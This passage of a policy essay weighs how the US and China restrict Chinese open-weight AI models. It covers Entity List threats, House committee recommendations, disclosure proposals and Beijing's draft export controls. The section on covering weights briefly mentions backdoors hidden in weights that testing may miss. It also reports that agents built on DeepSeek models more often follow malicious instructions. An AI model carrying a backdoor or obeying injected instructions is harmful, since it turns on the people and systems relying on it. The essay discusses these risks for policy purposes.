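The Trump administration was already considering action against Chinese developers before K3 appeared. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

K3's release in July revived the idea. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, says officials were considering procurement limits and security warnings that would discourage use of Chinese models without banning them. It also says putting a Chinese lab on the Entity List would effectively block American access to its technology.

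Z.ai's case suggests this is wrong, at least for published weights. Z.ai was already on the list when Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2. The list restricts exports, and downloading a file from a listed firm is not an export. A listing could still discourage a cloud company from making the separate agreement that Moonshot's licence requires, especially if the collaboration involved sending Moonshot technical information.

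A few days before Moonshot published K3's weights, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Uren thought some listings now seemed certain, but according to Zhou, there had been none by mid-October.

In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI supported the accusation, saying that six developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, had extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The accusation concerns how the companies built their models. It might justify punishing Moonshot, but it is not evidence of what K3 does on a customer's computer, and the comparison with Kaspersky and Huawei does not strengthen it.

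Industry groups, including the Little Tech Association, argued against broad restrictions. Just Security's essay points out that an industry letter of 27 July on open-weight models did not mention China. The letter therefore seems unlikely to have answered officials whose only concern was China.

By autumn, the US government was considering milder measures. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). In November, the administration was considering requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to three people who spoke to Reuters (AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The aim was to discourage such use without angering industry or Beijing. It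 was unclear whether the proposal would become a formal rule.

Such a notice would have to name the company hosting the model as well as the model itself. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, but it told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers. If its website said only that it used Qwen, a guest who had sent it a passport number could not tell whether Alibaba had received the number. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, welcomed the idea of a notice but said that risks remain even when companies run the models on their own infrastructure.

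On 20 November, Moolenaar's committee and the House Homeland Security Committee published their joint report. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's twelve recommendations, including a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials", which would presumably list the models inside a product. The report came out hours after President Trump returned from a notably warm meeting with Xi Jinping, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

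In late November 2026, DeepSeek was the only Chinese developer that Congress had barred by name from defence work. The wider restrictions were still bills, recommendations or ideas. AsiaOne reported that officials had stopped short of punishing Chinese AI companies, and a private American firm could still run R1, Qwen or Kimi on its own machines or through an American host. The US government had done the same with an Alibaba model, which helped people search proposed federal regulations on one of its websites.

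### Reasons for covering the weights

A backdoor in a model's weights can work without any connection to the developer, so a rule that covers only apps and hosted services doesn't protect against it. The Pentagon also cannot be sure that testing would find a backdoor. Refusing every model from a rival state is therefore a reasonable precaution for a system that helps choose military targets, particularly if an adequate domestic model is available.

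Some flaws that nobody planted are also in the weights, wherever the model is hosted. Remler (2026) reports in *Red Lines* that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Moving the model to Azure would not in itself change that. A customer also can't assume that an American host has checked the model. According to Just Security, Microsoft states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves the safety assessment to the customer.

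But officials can measure that kind of flaw, so they could set a standard and reject any model that fails it, whatever its origin. Just Security favours such standards as a first step towards restrictions. Remler thinks the threat from Chinese AI is serious, but the six recommendations in *Red Lines* are for testing, warnings and information sharing rather than a ban.

A rule that names developers also looks easier to enforce, because a procurement officer only has to ask who made the model. If the rule exempted self-hosted copies, someone would have to check each machine's network connections, its agent software and how it gets updates.

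Much of this simplicity disappears once people adapt the models. The House committees found that American use of Chinese models is already hard to track. If an officer asked which model a maintenance program used, the seller might name a small American firm, and the officer would then have to find out which model that firm had adapted. A rule that covers only apps and hosted services avoids this problem, because an agency can block the addresses of DeepSeek's app and API at its firewall.

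The committees also worry about dependence. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining low-cost exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This is good evidence that some people in China hope for dependence, but not that they have achieved it. A rule covering only services would not prevent dependence, since a company can come to rely on Qwen without ever contacting Alibaba. A sudden ban on the weights would force companies to pay for switching at once, as rural carriers had to when Congress ordered them to remove Huawei's equipment. A rule that applied only to new projects would be cheaper.

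Another of the committees' examples supports a different kind of rule, one that restricts the release of weights. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean financial institutions with a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Banning the model at those institutions would not have stopped the attacker. Governments that want to keep dangerous models away from criminals have to act before the weights are public, and only Beijing can do that for a Chinese model.

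### Reasons for stopping at the service

Just Security describes two ways the Commerce Department could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs. The department could name particular developers, as it did with Kaspersky, or define a whole category of technology, as it did in January 2025 with Chinese software and hardware for internet-connected cars. Because Moonshot has ongoing access to traffic sent to its API, the Kaspersky precedent fits that traffic but not a copy of K3 on an American company's own servers.

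The car rule is an even weaker precedent for restricting weights. Its final version exempted Chinese software completed before 17 March 2026, as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control maintained or altered it afterwards. The department evidently cared about who could still change the older software, and by the same reasoning it could exempt frozen weights.

A general ban would also raise free speech questions. In 1965 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A ban based on a model's answers about Tiananmen Square would face a similar objection, that Americans are entitled to read the Chinese government's views. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning is harder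 to apply to weights, because people can't read ideas in billions of numbers.

The government could more easily defend a rule about its own computers, because it would be choosing what to buy, not what the public may read. It could not defend a rule for everyone else simply by repeating the argument that won the TikTok case in the Supreme Court, because that argument was about data going to China.

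Uren opposes an outright ban because Chinese open-weight models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have proved useful in cyber security. Hugging Face needed one when American hosts refused its requests. Under a ban, law-abiding companies would have to give the models up, but criminals could keep using copies they had already downloaded. Thomson Reuters, the owner of Reuters, uses a version of Qwen that it has substantially retrained and runs entirely on its own infrastructure. A ban on derived models would presumably cover that version too, regardless of what the retraining had achieved.

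How much American users would lose under a broad rule depends on the alternatives, which are improving. In October 2026 the American company Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. If models like Beam turn out to be as good and as cheap as Kimi, the loss will be much smaller than it would have been in July.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about who the rule should cover. The Pentagon can bear the burden of a broad rule and has the most to lose from sabotage, so a ban on the weights is easiest to justify there. A shop that uses Qwen to sort customer complaints has little to fear from a backdoor, and a ban would deprive it of a cheap tool. Just Security argues that the line between critical and ordinary uses is unstable, because code that a model writes for a startup may later reach a defence contractor. That is true, but the contractor could inspect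 the code, as it should any outside code.

### China's line runs the other way

China is also considering restrictions on this trade. In June and early July 2026, its commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, says that the talks covered both open and closed models and that any limits might apply only to future ones. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed that developers of basic open-source tools should only have to file a notice, that more advanced models should need a security review, and that the most sensitive models should stay inside China.

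The draft export controls that followed on 16 October were milder. They cover 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and agents. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said foreigners could keep using even controlled models through apps, websites and APIs. The controls would apply to deploying the underlying technology on servers abroad. Open-source releases would get automatic licences. An October report on AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, adds that the draft exempts technology that is already public.

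Suppose a French bank wants to use Alibaba's models:

- It can send its questions to Alibaba's API, and the draft would not interfere.
- If it wants a private copy of a restricted, unpublished model on its own servers, Alibaba would need a licence to export it.
- It can download a version of Qwen that is already public, because the exemption covers it.

The Italian and Czech measures restricted DeepSeek's services but not local copies of its models, while Beijing's draft would control local copies and leave the services alone. Each government is guarding against the form of access that gives the other side more control. If the bank uses Alibaba's model through the API, Alibaba earns a fee, can read the questions and can end the service, and Beijing can put pressure on Alibaba. If the bank has a local copy, Alibaba loses those powers, and the bank's engineers or a thief could study a model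 that Alibaba had kept secret.

The draft supports the view that developers lose control of weights when they hand them over, because a government that could recall or alter the copies abroad would have less need to license them before they left. The support is only modest, since Beijing would have a reason to protect a secret model even if Alibaba could switch off every copy.

Public weights fit this pattern less neatly, since China lets companies publish them even though it then loses control of them. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) suggests that China may benefit in return because free models put Chinese technology into businesses around the world, win customers for Chinese clouds and help startups attract money and staff. They also let developers with too few chips reach users they could not serve themselves. American hosts also gain because they can charge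 for running a model they did not pay to train.

Webster argues that Beijing has not settled how to balance these gains against security. In a July speech, Xi called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. The Chinese government could have stopped the release of GLM 5.2 or K3, so it evidently found the risk acceptable. Webster thinks cyber attacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change its mind than fear of dissidents, whom it already watches closely.

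The US government, meanwhile, has moved to control remote access to American technology. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone until the government relaxed the order. In November the administration issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

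Remote users never receive a copy of the weights, but they can use the model, which may be enough for hacking or distillation. Beijing's draft leaves remote access to Chinese models open, although the July talks suggest that Beijing might not leave it open for much stronger ones.

A foreign agency that distrusts Chinese hosts and cannot get a licensed private copy would have to rely on public weights. Its access to new weights would depend on Beijing continuing to approve their release.
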